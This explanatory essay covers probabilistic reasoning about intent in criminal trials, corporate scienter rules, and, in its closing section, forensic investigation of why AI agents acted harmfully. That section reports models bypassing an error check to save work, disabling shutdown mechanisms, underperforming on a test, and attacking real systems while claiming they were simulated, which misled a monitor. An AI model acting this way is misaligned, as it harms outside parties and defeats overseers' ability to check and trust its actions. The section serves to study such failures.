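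Suppose a juror starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the courier knew about the drugs, a probability of 20 per cent. She then hears that the courier received far too much money for the drive, deleted her messages at the border and told an officer a false story about the car. If each fact has a likelihood ratio of 5 and they are independent, the calculation is:

1/4 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 31.25

The odds are now about 31 to 1 that she knew, or 97 per cent. But suppose that instead of deleting her messages, she repeated the false story to a second officer a few minutes later. Anyone who had told it once would almost certainly tell it again, whether or not she knew about the drugs, so the repetition has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The odds are then only 1/4 × 5 × 5, or about 6 to 1, which is 86 per cent. A prosecutor could tell the jury that there are three pieces of evidence in either case, but only the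 first case reaches the 91 per cent needed if a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Youssef* (2018), a bank robbery case, Youssef's DNA was on one item connected to the bank and another connected to the getaway car. An innocent man might have touched either item earlier, but the two findings were harder to explain together because an innocent explanation had to cover both.

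Like the California instruction on essential facts, the High Court of Australia's *Shepherd v The Queen* (1990) requires proof beyond reasonable doubt of any fact that is an indispensable link in the reasoning towards guilt, but not of every fact that only adds support, like a strand in a rope. Otherwise jurors would have to disregard several moderately strong pieces of evidence that together leave little room for doubt.

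### Whether proof is a probability

These calculations assume that "beyond reasonable doubt" means roughly a high probability. Judges generally refuse to give jurors a figure, but researchers have asked people for one. In a survey of 171 American federal judges that C.M.A. McCauliff published in 1982, the average was about 90 per cent, with answers ranging from 50 to 100. Researchers who calculate the threshold from how bad people think wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are often get lower figures. People may endorse a demanding standard without applying it, or they may be bad at expressing their beliefs as numbers.

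The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) that ordinary probability does not describe legal proof. One of his arguments, the conjunction problem, arises because crimes have several elements. Suppose a juror is separately 95 per cent sure that the defendant fired the gun, that the shot caused the death and that he meant to kill. If her threshold for proof is 91 per cent, she has found every element proved. But if the elements are independent, the probability that all three are true is only 86 per cent, so she would convict even though the probability of guilt is below her threshold.

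Defenders of a probability threshold can reply that jurors should apply it to all the elements together. This removes the contradiction, but the more elements a crime has, the higher the standard the prosecution must then meet for each one, and judges do not tell jurors this. The problem is often smaller than the example suggests, because the elements are related. Evidence that a man planned a killing also makes it more likely that he fired the shot.

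Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, two American evidence scholars, offer a different account, relative plausibility. They argue that jurors compare whole explanations of the evidence, much as in the story model, rather than calculate the probability of each element, and that jurors should convict if a plausible explanation includes guilt and no plausible explanation is consistent with innocence. This test is close to what Alderson told the jury in 1838.

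Relative plausibility is probably the better description of how jurors think, but they still need probability. They need to know how unlikely an explanation must be before they can dismiss it. They could also go wrong by dismissing innocent explanations one at a time. If there are four mutually exclusive explanations, each with a 5 per cent chance of being true, there is a 20 per cent chance that one of them is true. Allen and Pardo can answer that a defendant may offer several explanations as alternatives and jurors may consider them jointly. But a juror has to do something very like adding their probabilities to see why the alternatives are stronger together.

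### Reluctance to rely on statistics

Experiments suggest that people want more from evidence than a high probability. In *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability*, Gary Wells (1992) asked people about a woman who sued the Blue Bus Company because a bus had killed her dog. In one version, the company ran 80 per cent of the buses on that road. In another, a witness had identified the bus as blue, and such identifications were right 80 per cent of the time. People gave the company about an 80 per cent chance of being responsible in both versions, but were far more willing to find it liable on the witness's evidence. An 80 per cent chance should have been enough in either version, because this was a civil case.

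Wells suggested that people want evidence whose truth depends on what happened. If another company's bus had killed the dog, the witness would be wrong, but the traffic figures would still be correct. This preference is not obviously irrational. If courts relied on the traffic figures alone, the Blue Bus Company would lose every such case, including the one in five in which it was innocent, and its drivers would gain little by being careful.

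The reluctance extends beyond statistical evidence. In *Seeing Is Believing* (2014), Eyal Zamir, Ilana Ritov and Doron Teichman reported four experiments on what they call an anti-inference bias. People were much more willing to convict a driver of speeding if a speed camera had caught him than if his speed had to be calculated from the times he passed two cameras. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for how likely people thought it was that he had been speeding.

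This bias might protect defendants whose intent is in dispute, since jurors nearly always have to infer intent. The bias could also make confessions too persuasive, because a confession feels like direct evidence of intent even if a detective supplied the words.

### "Most couriers know"

In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a generalisation about the mental states of a whole group. In August 2020, Delilah Diaz drove from Mexico to the U.S. border with 54 pounds of methamphetamine, worth an estimated $368,550, hidden in the car. She said the car belonged to her boyfriend and that she did not know about the drugs. But she had seen him only two or three times and did not know his phone number or where he lived. She also had a second phone, which she said was locked and came from a friend she preferred not to name.

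At trial, Andrew Flood, a Homeland Security agent, testified as an expert that "in most circumstances, the driver knows". He explained that traffickers risk losing the drugs if they use an unwitting driver, though he acknowledged that they sometimes do. The jury convicted Diaz. Before sentencing, she admitted that she had made up the boyfriend and had previously smuggled drugs. The verdict seems to have been correct, but that does not settle whether the jury should have heard Flood's opinion.

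Rule 704(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence forbids an expert in a criminal case from stating an opinion about whether the defendant had the mental state the crime requires. Congress adopted it after psychiatrists gave conflicting opinions on the sanity of John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan.

Six justices held that Flood had not broken the rule. Justice Thomas reasoned that an expert who says *all* couriers know they are carrying drugs is also saying that Diaz knew, because she is one of them. An expert who says *most* couriers know leaves the jury to decide whether Diaz did. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed and added that defendants also benefit from such evidence. For example, an expert could explain how people with severe schizophrenia usually understand their own violent acts.

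Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed out that everyone agreed Flood could not have said that Diaz "most likely knew". He could not see why Flood should be allowed to say the same of most people exactly like her. He also asked what would happen if an expert put the figure at 99 per cent, and how the testimony could be relevant to Diaz's trial if it was not about her state of mind.

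Gorsuch's argument is stronger. A juror who knows only that Diaz was a courier, and that most couriers know they are carrying drugs, should conclude that she probably knew. Thomas is right that the jury can reject that conclusion based on the other evidence, but it could also do so if Flood had testified that Diaz herself knew.

The word "most" is also too vague to be much use. Suppose the holes in Diaz's story have a likelihood ratio of 5. If 51 per cent of couriers know, the probability that she knew is about 84 per cent, but if 99 per cent know, it is 99.8 per cent. Either figure for couriers would be the same whether or not Diaz herself knew, just as the traffic figures would be the same whichever bus killed the dog. An innocent driver, though, would be less likely to have such holes in her story. Jurors could also count the size of the load twice, once as evidence that Diaz knew and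 again as part of Flood's reason for thinking that couriers usually do.

Excluding Flood's testimony might not have kept group generalisations out of the trial. Gorsuch wanted prosecutors to rely on facts such as the value of the drugs, but jurors would infer knowledge from that value only if they believed that traffickers rarely entrust such valuable drugs to someone unaware of them. Courts have long accepted such reasoning from jurors. In *Barnes v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed jurors to infer guilty knowledge from a man's possession of recently stolen Treasury cheques, payable to people he did not know, when he had no plausible innocent explanation. Evidence professors Brown and Murphy (2024) argue in *In Opinion on 704(b), the Majority and Dissent Reveal Ignorance* that both sides in *Diaz* misunderstood how people commonly infer mental states.

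The stronger objection to Flood's testimony is that nobody knows how many couriers are unwitting. Government experts used to testify that all couriers know what they are carrying, until evidence that some do not forced prosecutors to back away from that claim. Gorsuch also noticed that the reasoning is circular, because if an agent's testimony helps to convict a courier, an expert at the next trial can cite that conviction as another example of a courier who knew. *Diaz* settled only the meaning of Rule 704(b), so a defendant can still ask the judge to exclude such an expert as unreliable or unfairly prejudicial.

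## Attributing knowledge and intent to companies

In the trial of a courier such as Delilah Diaz, the jury has to decide what one person knew or intended. A company acts through many people, and perhaps none of them has all the knowledge and intent that the crime requires. One employee signs a false report, another knows that the figures are wrong, and a third set the sales target that tempted somebody to change them. If the company's liability depends on *scienter*, meaning guilty knowledge or intent, the court has to decide whose state of mind counts as the company's.

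### An employee's intent

American federal courts apply the broadest rule, attributing to a company the knowledge and intent of almost any employee. The rule comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was normally 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers secretly agreed to charge one Detroit dealer 18 cents so that he would not send his sugar by water. The railroad collected the full rate and later refunded the difference, which federal law forbade. A jury convicted the assistant traffic manager and the company, and the judge fined him $6,000 and the company $108,000.

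The jurors inferred intent from the managers' secrecy. The sugar companies' agent had marked a letter "private and confidential", the railroad had paid the refunds with bank drafts instead of its own cheques, and a book recording the claims had disappeared. Once the jurors were sure of the managers' purpose, they needed no further evidence of the company's purpose.

The railroad's lawyers objected that the fine punished innocent shareholders, who had never authorised the rebates. Justice Day answered that the ban on rebates had been impossible to enforce when only individuals could be punished, because the company kept the benefit. That is a good reason to fine companies, but it does not show that they have intentions. Day also quoted a textbook argument that a corporation able to level mountains and run trains can intend to do so. This is less convincing, because a thing can level a mountain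 without intending to, as a glacier does.

The Ninth Circuit applied the rule broadly in *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972). A hotel's purchasing agent had threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local campaign to attract conventions. His managers said they had told him not to take part, but the court upheld Hilton's conviction under competition law. If instructions were a complete defence, a company could avoid conviction by forbidding a crime in writing, even if it then promoted the employees who committed it. But a company that meant its instructions is also liable under the rule, so a conviction shows little about the company except that it employed the offender.

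### The directing mind

English judges looked for a company's state of mind in much more senior people. *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), a House of Lords case, arose from a poster in a Northwich supermarket that advertised washing powder at 2s 11d, a shilling off. When the reduced packs ran out, an assistant put out ordinary ones without telling the manager, Mr Clement. Clement had not checked the shelf, but he wrote "All special offers O.K." in his record book. A pensioner had to pay 3s 11d, and magistrates fined Tesco £25.

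The offence did not require a guilty mind, but Tesco had a defence if someone else was at fault and the company itself had shown all due diligence. The Lords therefore had to decide whether the carelessness of Clement, a shop manager, was Tesco's own. Lord Reid reasoned that a company has no mind and must act through people. Directors and other superior officers who run the company act *as* the company, and so does anyone to whom they give full discretion over part of its management. Subordinates who carry out orders do not, even if they have some discretion. Clement ran one of several hundred shops and had three layers of supervisors between him and the board. The Lords held that his carelessness was not Tesco's and quashed the conviction.

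Hansard (1971) records an MP's complaint that nobody had expected a large concern "to escape simply by blaming one of its managers". A minister replied that the decision had not significantly affected the protection of shoppers. His reply was reasonable for this offence, because Tesco still had to show that it had trained and supervised Clement properly. But the same identification rule applies to crimes that require intent, where the company does not have to show this. A company that supervises its staff very badly can still avoid conviction for those crimes if nobody near the top takes part.

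Even a chief executive's intent does not always count as the company's. According to *Corporate Prosecutions*, guidance shared by the Crown Prosecution Service and the Serious Fraud Office, courts do not assume that a director is the company's directing mind for all purposes. The director must have had full discretion, independent of the board, over the matter in question. The guidance bases this on a 2018 case about fees that Barclays paid to Qatari investors. The fraud charges against the bank failed because its board had not given the executives involved, including the chief executive, that discretion over the deal. The executives who stood trial were later acquitted.

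The rule therefore favours companies that spread authority widely. Small businesses are often easier to prosecute, as the law firm Gateley's briefing *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* points out. If the owner of a three-person building firm lies to a customer, prosecutors can easily identify the directing mind.

### Senior managers and failures to prevent crime

In December 2023, Parliament lowered the seniority required for fraud, bribery and other economic crimes, making a company guilty if a senior manager committed one of them within the actual or apparent scope of his authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this rule to every UK offence from 29 June 2026. In *Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026*, Burrell, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) call the extension a watershed. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing the whole or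 a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to manage them. Clement, who managed one Tesco shop, would probably still fall outside this definition because the shop was a tiny part of the company's business, but the regional director above him might fall within it.

A commentary on Mondaq notes that prosecutors do not have to show that the company authorised the crime or knew about it. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), another law firm's briefing, adds that good compliance procedures are no defence and that the manager need not have meant to benefit the company. A manager who diverts the company's money into his own account could therefore, in theory, make the company guilty of defrauding itself. American law avoids this by requiring an intention to benefit the company. This is sensible, because an employee who cheats customers to win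 orders is at least pursuing the company's business, while one who robs his employer is not. Prosecutors may never bring such a case, and as of May 2026 they had not brought any under the 2023 version.

Parliament has also created offences that do not require the company to have any state of mind. Since 1 September 2025, a large organisation has been liable if it fails to prevent fraud by an employee, agent or other "associated person". The associated person must have intended to benefit the organisation or, in some cases, its clients, according to the UK government's guidance on the offence, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024). An organisation is large if it meets two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million and more than 250 employees.

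Prosecutors still have to prove the fraudster's intent in the usual way. The company then has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors that a lack of records about such procedures can be evidence.

Suppose a salesman at a large company lies to customers to win orders, against company policy, and nobody above him knows. The four rules treat the company differently:

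| Rule | Whose intent the prosecution must prove | Is the company guilty? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *New York Central* | Any employee's, if he was doing his job and meant to benefit the company | Yes, of fraud |
| *Tesco* | That of someone who acts as the company | No |
| Section 250 | A senior manager's | No |
| Failure to prevent fraud | Any associated person's, if he meant to benefit the company or its clients | Yes, of failing to prevent fraud, unless it had reasonable procedures |

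The last offence has the most accurate name, because it makes the company liable for bad supervision, not for lying. That charge alone may be too mild if the directors wanted the salesman to lie, but prosecutors can then charge fraud as well.

### Adding up what employees knew

All these rules require at least one person to have the guilty state of mind. In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, considered whether a company can know something that no single employee knows.

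Banks had to report any cash transaction over $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, James McDonough handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The bank did not report the withdrawals at the time. To convict the bank, the jury had to find that it knew of its duty to report and specifically intended to violate that duty.

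The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so the bank knew the whole reporting rule if its employees between them knew every part of it. The bank's lawyers objected that jurors might convict it merely for poor internal communications. The appeal judges replied that companies divide knowledge among employees as they divide work, and cannot claim innocence on the ground that no single employee knew the whole rule.

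The reply is persuasive about responsibility, because the bank had the duty to report, decided who learned what, and could have arranged for the right people to talk to each other. But it does not show that the bank knew the rule in the ordinary sense, because two employees who have never spoken cannot put two facts together as one person who learns both can. "Collective knowledge" is better understood as a duty to combine information than as a description of what anyone thought.

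The judge did not let jurors combine employees' intentions in the same way. They could find that the bank acted willfully only if an employee had willfully failed to file a report or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". To assess indifference, the judge told them to consider how the bank trained its staff, checked their work and responded to warnings.

Courts have good reason to treat knowledge and intent differently. Knowledge can consist of separate facts, so it makes some sense to add together what a bank's employees know. An intention is a commitment to do something, and usually depends on seeing how the facts fit together. Suppose a teller skips a form because she is busy, and her supervisor wants to keep a valuable customer happy. Neither has decided to break the law, and combining their aims does not produce such a decision.

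Some judges are wary of combining employees' knowledge too, especially when knowledge is what makes the conduct wrongful. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected a jury instruction on collective knowledge. The court feared that a plaintiff could prove guilty knowledge by combining pieces of information that different employees held innocently.

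Prosecutors may not have needed the collective knowledge doctrine to show that the Bank of New England knew the reporting rule. In a May 1983 memo, every branch manager and head teller was instructed to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. Simona Wong, a former teller, testified that a head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable but once deliberately left one unreported because he was "a good customer". Yet the jury acquitted that head teller, another head teller and McDonough. Perhaps the jurors doubted Wong's testimony and convicted the bank for its indifference.

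The 31 failures to report could all have come from one misunderstanding of the rule, so the bank's later behaviour is better evidence of intent. On 7 August 1984, law enforcement officers told the branch that McDonough's transactions were reportable. It still had time to report his 31 July withdrawal within the 15-day limit, but did not. The bank reported nothing until May 1985, after a grand jury subpoena. Misunderstanding no longer explains this, although a bank under investigation may have other reasons for keeping quiet.

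The appeal judges upheld the verdict. They accepted flagrant indifference as willfulness because the Supreme Court had defined willfulness that way for some regulatory laws. Under that definition, the jury could convict the bank without finding that anyone had decided to break the law.

### Comparing explanations of a false statement

Investors who sue a company for fraud usually have to address its state of mind before they can demand its internal documents. Under a 1995 federal law, their complaint must allege facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), shareholders claimed that Tellabs, which made equipment for fibre-optic networks, and its chief executive had described demand for its products as strong when it was falling. The U.S. Supreme Court told judges how to decide whether such an inference is strong:

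- Assume that the facts in the complaint are true.
- Consider them all together, not one at a time.
- Compare the guilty explanation with the innocent ones. The complaint survives only if the inference of scienter is "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference".

Under the Court's test, judges compare how well the facts fit guilt with how well they fit innocence, as a likelihood ratio does. They also cannot treat one missing fact as decisive. The chief executive's lack of a financial motive counted in his favour, but the shareholders could still proceed if the rest of the complaint was strong enough.

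Under this test, the investors' case can proceed if fraud and an innocent explanation are equally plausible. Justice Scalia objected that if a jade falcon vanished from a room to which only two people had access, nobody would say there was a "strong inference" that one of them in particular had taken it. He was right about ordinary English, but the majority's rule is easier to defend as a way of deciding which cases deserve a closer look, since investors must still prove at trial that fraud is more likely than not.

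The words "any opposing inference" are also ambiguous, because a judge could compare fraud with each innocent explanation separately or with all of them combined. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the executives lied, a 30 per cent chance that they made an honest mistake and a 30 per cent chance that a subordinate deceived them. Fraud is more compelling than either innocent explanation, so the case would proceed under the first reading. It would not proceed under the second, because the executives are probably innocent.

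When the Tellabs case returned to the Seventh Circuit, Judge Posner considered whether investors must identify the executive who lied. He imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. Somebody senior enough to know the truth must have approved the announcement, even if outsiders cannot say who. Posner inferred that at least one person was guilty, rather than adding up what innocent employees knew. That inference is much safer when the falsehood is enormous and concerns the company's main products. He found the inference against Tellabs strong enough.

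A company may also argue that its statement was defensible, whatever its executives privately thought. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), another civil case about false claims. Whistleblowers accused two supermarket pharmacy chains of telling government health programmes that their "usual and customary" prices were higher than what many customers paid. A lower court had ruled for the chains because a reasonable person could have read the phrase as their lawyers did. The justices unanimously held that scienter depends on what the chains themselves believed when they submitted the claims.

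Justice Thomas gave the example of a driver who sees a sign that reads only "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". The sign is vague, but the driver cannot rely on that if a police officer has already told him that anything over 50 miles an hour is unreasonable. For a company, an email from its own lawyer might serve as the officer's warning. Employees may therefore stop writing down their doubts, but a company that arranges not to hear about problems may be no better off, because the law on false claims treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

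### Intention in a company's systems

Under section 12.3 of Australia's federal Criminal Code, prosecutors can prove that a company authorised or permitted an offence through the state of mind of its board or a senior manager. They can also do so without relying on any individual's state of mind, by proving that the company's culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance", or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Culture includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices, either across the company or in the relevant part of it. For example, jurors can consider whether a bank's branches rewarded false sales, even if its manual forbade them.

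Prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions. "Culture" is vague, and it may vary within a company. Failing to maintain a good culture also seems closer to negligence than to intent, although the section allows prosecutors to use it to prove intention, knowledge or recklessness.

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, proposes a more specific method, which she calls systems intentionality. She argues that a company's systems, policies and practices show what it intends, because they are how it makes decisions and carries them out. Suppose a financial firm automatically charges customers a yearly fee for advice but has no way of checking whether anyone has advised them. On Bant's approach, a court can ask what the system was set up to do, and whether the firm kept running it after customers complained of paying for advice they never received. The court does not need to find an executive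 who intended those charges.

The High Court of Australia considered a harmful system in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). Captain Cook College offered courses that students could pay for with government loans. Some recruiting agents signed up people who were unsuitable or did not understand that they were taking on a debt. College staff phoned new students to check their enrolment, and the college withdrew students who had not engaged with their course before the debt became due. In 2015, when its revenue was under pressure, the college removed both safeguards.

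The High Court unanimously upheld a finding that the college had acted unconscionably, under a consumer law that covers a "system of conduct or pattern of behaviour". The court relied heavily on the college's removal of the safeguards. The college knew that its calls to students guarded against dishonest agents, and it could expect more revenue if it stopped them. If it had never made the calls, it might not have thought about dishonest agents at all. Justice Edelman also drew on Bant's idea that a company's state of mind can be inferred from its systems.

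The case is better support for using a company's systems as evidence than for holding a company liable when no individual is guilty. A senior executive, Blake Wills, knew about the changes and their risks, and the court upheld his liability too. It was also a civil case, and unconscionable conduct does not require an intention to harm students, so no court had to decide whether the college wanted them to end up in debt for nothing or merely accepted that risk because it wanted the money.

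That distinction creates the most serious difficulty for Bant's approach. Systems often do things nobody planned. A payroll program may underpay thousands of workers because of a coding error. Inferring that the company intended this would repeat the mistake in *DPP v Smith*, where the Lords let a jury attribute an intention to a driver because of what his conduct was likely to cause. Defenders can answer that a company, unlike a driver in a panic, has months to notice the results and change course. If managers receive reports of the underpayment and leave the program alone, error becomes a much less plausible explanation for the continued underpayment.

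A bank might pay staff purely for the number of accounts they open because it wants fake accounts, or because it wants growth and has given no thought to fraud. The bonus scheme alone may therefore show only that the bank did not care. To distinguish intent from carelessness, a court needs evidence that would be unlikely if the bank were merely careless, such as a rule exempting the best sellers from checks or a decision to stop counting complaints.

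## How investigators test why an AI system acted

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm that nobody asked for, its developers face a question much like the one about the bank's bonus scheme. The system is often an AI agent, a program built around a language model such as Anthropic's Claude. An agent carries out a task step by step, running a command, reading the result and choosing what to do next.

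The reason for a harmful action affects how to prevent the next one. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay by AI safety researchers, gives the example of an agent deleting the code that monitors it. If the agent was only trying to make the system faster, a rule that blocks deletions until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it may look for a way around the rule.

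Investigators have two sources of evidence that a criminal court lacks. Many agents write out their reasoning before each step (their "chain of thought"), and investigators can read it afterwards. They can also rerun an agent from a saved point. Apart from its training, a model's only information about its task is the written record so far, so investigators can cut the record at a chosen step, change a sentence and let the model continue. Its output is partly random, so they repeat this many times and count how often it takes the same action. A court that could do this could have replayed Woolmington's visit a hundred times with Violet refusing to come home and a hundred times with her agreeing, and compared how often the gun fired.

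A model's written reasoning can leave out things that affected what it did. A rerun requires a full record and a copy of the files the agent was using. If the agent was also using live websites, investigators have to simulate the sites' responses.

### Mistakes and misalignment

In model forensics, investigators read an AI system's reasoning and rerun the system under changed conditions to find out why it took a harmful action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* classes the action as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it, and as misalignment if the system knew it was going against what the user wanted and went ahead anyway.

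*Model Incrimination*, a research paper from the same project, describes a two-step method. Investigators first read the model's reasoning to form hypotheses about why it acted. They then work out what each hypothesis predicts will happen if they change the instructions or surroundings, and test those predictions. A change is useful only if the hypotheses predict different results.

Two cases in the essay show how this can clear a model of apparent malice. In one, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda studied models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, despite being instructed not to. This looked like self-preservation, but the models might also have been unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction had priority, the behaviour disappeared. A model that was trying to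 survive would have had just as much reason to resist after the clarification.

In the other case, the model DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a maths test after reading a document about what would happen to it if it scored too well. Its reasoning showed that it often took the document as an instruction to do badly, although it had seemed to be hiding its abilities to avoid the consequences. The mistake is understandable, because documents in its training tasks are usually there for a reason.

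The essay lists ten cases with benign explanations. These were chosen to make a point, so they do not show how often alarming behaviour is innocent.

### Why Kimi K2 took a shortcut

The same researchers studied a model that seemed to be cutting corners on purpose. They asked Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, to add an automatic error check to a software library and then save its changes to the project. The library contained many errors, so the new check blocked the model from saving anything. The model could either fix all the errors or bypass the check, which would violate its instructions. It bypassed the check in 13 per cent of runs, often after writing that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

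The researchers first asked whether the model, Kimi, was avoiding effort or had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. But a model that was unable to fix so many errors could show the same pattern. If Kimi had instead thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have said so when asked what someone else should do in that situation, but it never did. The researchers concluded that Kimi has a real tendency to choose actions that take less effort.

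They then asked whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would check, expecting a model with something to hide to choose a narrow review more often after taking the shortcut, but Kimi did not. The researchers treat this as weak evidence of innocence, because the model may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice or been willing to take the shortcut but not to hide it. To use invented numbers, if 30 in 100 models that knowingly disobeyed would choose the narrow review, as would 1 in 100 that did not, then not choosing it has a likelihood ratio of 70 ÷ 99, or about 0.71, for knowing disobedience. That is only slight evidence in the model's favour.

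A model's stated reasons can also be a poor guide to which reason mattered most. Aditya and Gerson gave a later model, Kimi K2.5, a draft email asking investors for money and told it to make the pitch more compelling. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used its product to monitor ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model warned the investors in 65 per cent of runs. Removing the ethically troubling material cut this to 35 per cent, a much larger effect than any other single change had. Yet ethics was not the reason the model cited most often.

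Ethics also explained only part of the model's behaviour. The model disclosed the problem in 88 per cent of runs when the email was going to the company's board, but in only 23 per cent when it was going to a regulator, which could have acted on the surveillance. The model seems to have been responding partly to whether the reader had money at stake. An investigator who read only the model's reasoning could easily have missed this.

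### Claude Mythos 5 and the simulated internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) applied similar methods to a much more serious case. A configuration mistake during a cybersecurity exercise gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the real internet, and the model took harmful actions against real systems while repeatedly writing that they were simulated.

If the model made an honest mistake, better evidence that the systems were real should have stopped it. That evidence should have made little difference if the model already knew they were real or did not care.

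Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise that the outputs it had seen came from real systems. It showed each output from the incident separately to other instances of the model, which classified 79 per cent as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled only about 1 per cent of the outputs as real. It had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest were real.

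The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because Anthropic asked the separate instances directly, while the model in the incident was busy with its task. The model had also read in its instructions that it had no internet access, which was a good reason to initially believe it was in a simulation. But that belief should have weakened as the evidence accumulated. Suppose the odds were initially 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign of reality was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent signs would multiply the odds of reality by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, making the two explanations about equally likely. The signs were not fully independent, since an elaborate simulation might include many of them, but the model saw far more than ten.

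Anthropic then reran the model from points before the most serious actions and changed the information it was given. The first two rows of the table describe reruns that began just before the model committed to its plan.

| Change to the record | What the model wrote | What the model did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearer signs that the internet was real | Mentioned that it might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11% | About 45% went ahead, much as before |
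| Signs that the internet was simulated | Almost never mentioned that it might be real | About 45% went ahead |
| A plain statement that the target was live on the public internet | | None took the original action, but 22% looked for a simulated way to do it |
| A reminder of the limits of the task, just before the next step | | 90% stopped |
| The same reminder, three steps earlier | | 40% stopped |

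The first two rows are strong evidence against an honest mistake. If the model had acted only because it was sure that the internet was simulated, the clearer signs should have reduced its harmful actions as well as changing what it wrote. Instead, it often noted that the system might be real and carried on.

The plain statement that the target was real complicates the opposite explanation, that the model had known this all along and had not cared. If that were so, the statement should have changed nothing. The model may really have been unsure until then. But the statement also made it much harder for the model to keep writing that the target was simulated, and a person who relies on an excuse may stop what he is doing when someone takes the excuse away, even if he never quite believed it.

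The last two rows suggest that the model's own recent activity helped keep it going. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in two other incidents. Aditya and Gerson similarly found that DeepSeek R1 deceived in one experiment to stay consistent with earlier behaviour they had written into its record.

### What the model admitted

Anthropic also stopped at many points in the record and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged in most of its answers that they might. By the time it carried out the plan, it almost never did. The evidence had not weakened, so Anthropic took the change as a sign that the model was interpreting new evidence to suit what it was already doing.

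The answers also depended on who was supposed to read them. When Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators would not see, admissions of possible harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent. The model may have held back its doubts when it expected people to read them, or the request for a private note may have encouraged speculation. The model still denied or failed to mention possible harm in nearly three-quarters of the private answers.

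When the model did admit some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back what it was doing in only 7 per cent.

Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts inside the model, using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. At 44 of the 234 steps where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the tool produced a translation indicating that the environment was real. Anthropic regards this as only weak evidence because the tool's translations can include made-up content.

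The model's account of its actions affected monitoring whether or not it was sincere. One of Anthropic's language-model monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions when it could read the reasoning, because the talk of simulation led it to classify them as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. An agent's reasoning is useful for forming hypotheses, but a monitor that relies on it can treat the agent's excuses as valid.

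### The same kind of harm for a different reason

Another incident in the assessment shows why investigators should not assume that similar actions have the same cause. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name closely resembled that of the fictional target in its exercise. It wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but treated the company as part of the exercise.

This suggested that the model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, and the reruns supported that. In unchanged reruns, the model engaged with the real company's system about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23 per cent, and in most of those reruns the model only read information. A direct instruction from the operator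 reduced the figure to zero.

Opus 4.7 was still reckless, because it rarely asked whether it had permission. When Anthropic first asked it whether it had permission, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. When Anthropic asked who had given the permission, it said every time that it had none.

A third incident shows how much a single run can mislead. An unreleased research model attacked a real organisation's systems but stopped when it recognised the company's name. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the original outcome was lucky and does not show that the model dependably respects outsiders. The name did matter, since the model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the name with a fictional one.

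### Anthropic's conclusions and their limits

In July 2026, Anthropic described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that claim, saying it should not have made such strong statements about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said. It now blames biased reasoning, which favoured whatever allowed the model to continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest, or that any of the models had goals beyond the task.

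Anthropic acknowledges several weaknesses in its methods:

- The answers to its questions changed with the wording.
- Edited records and simulated replies cannot perfectly reproduce the original conditions.
- A rerun that starts midway includes the model's earlier misconduct, which may encourage it to continue.
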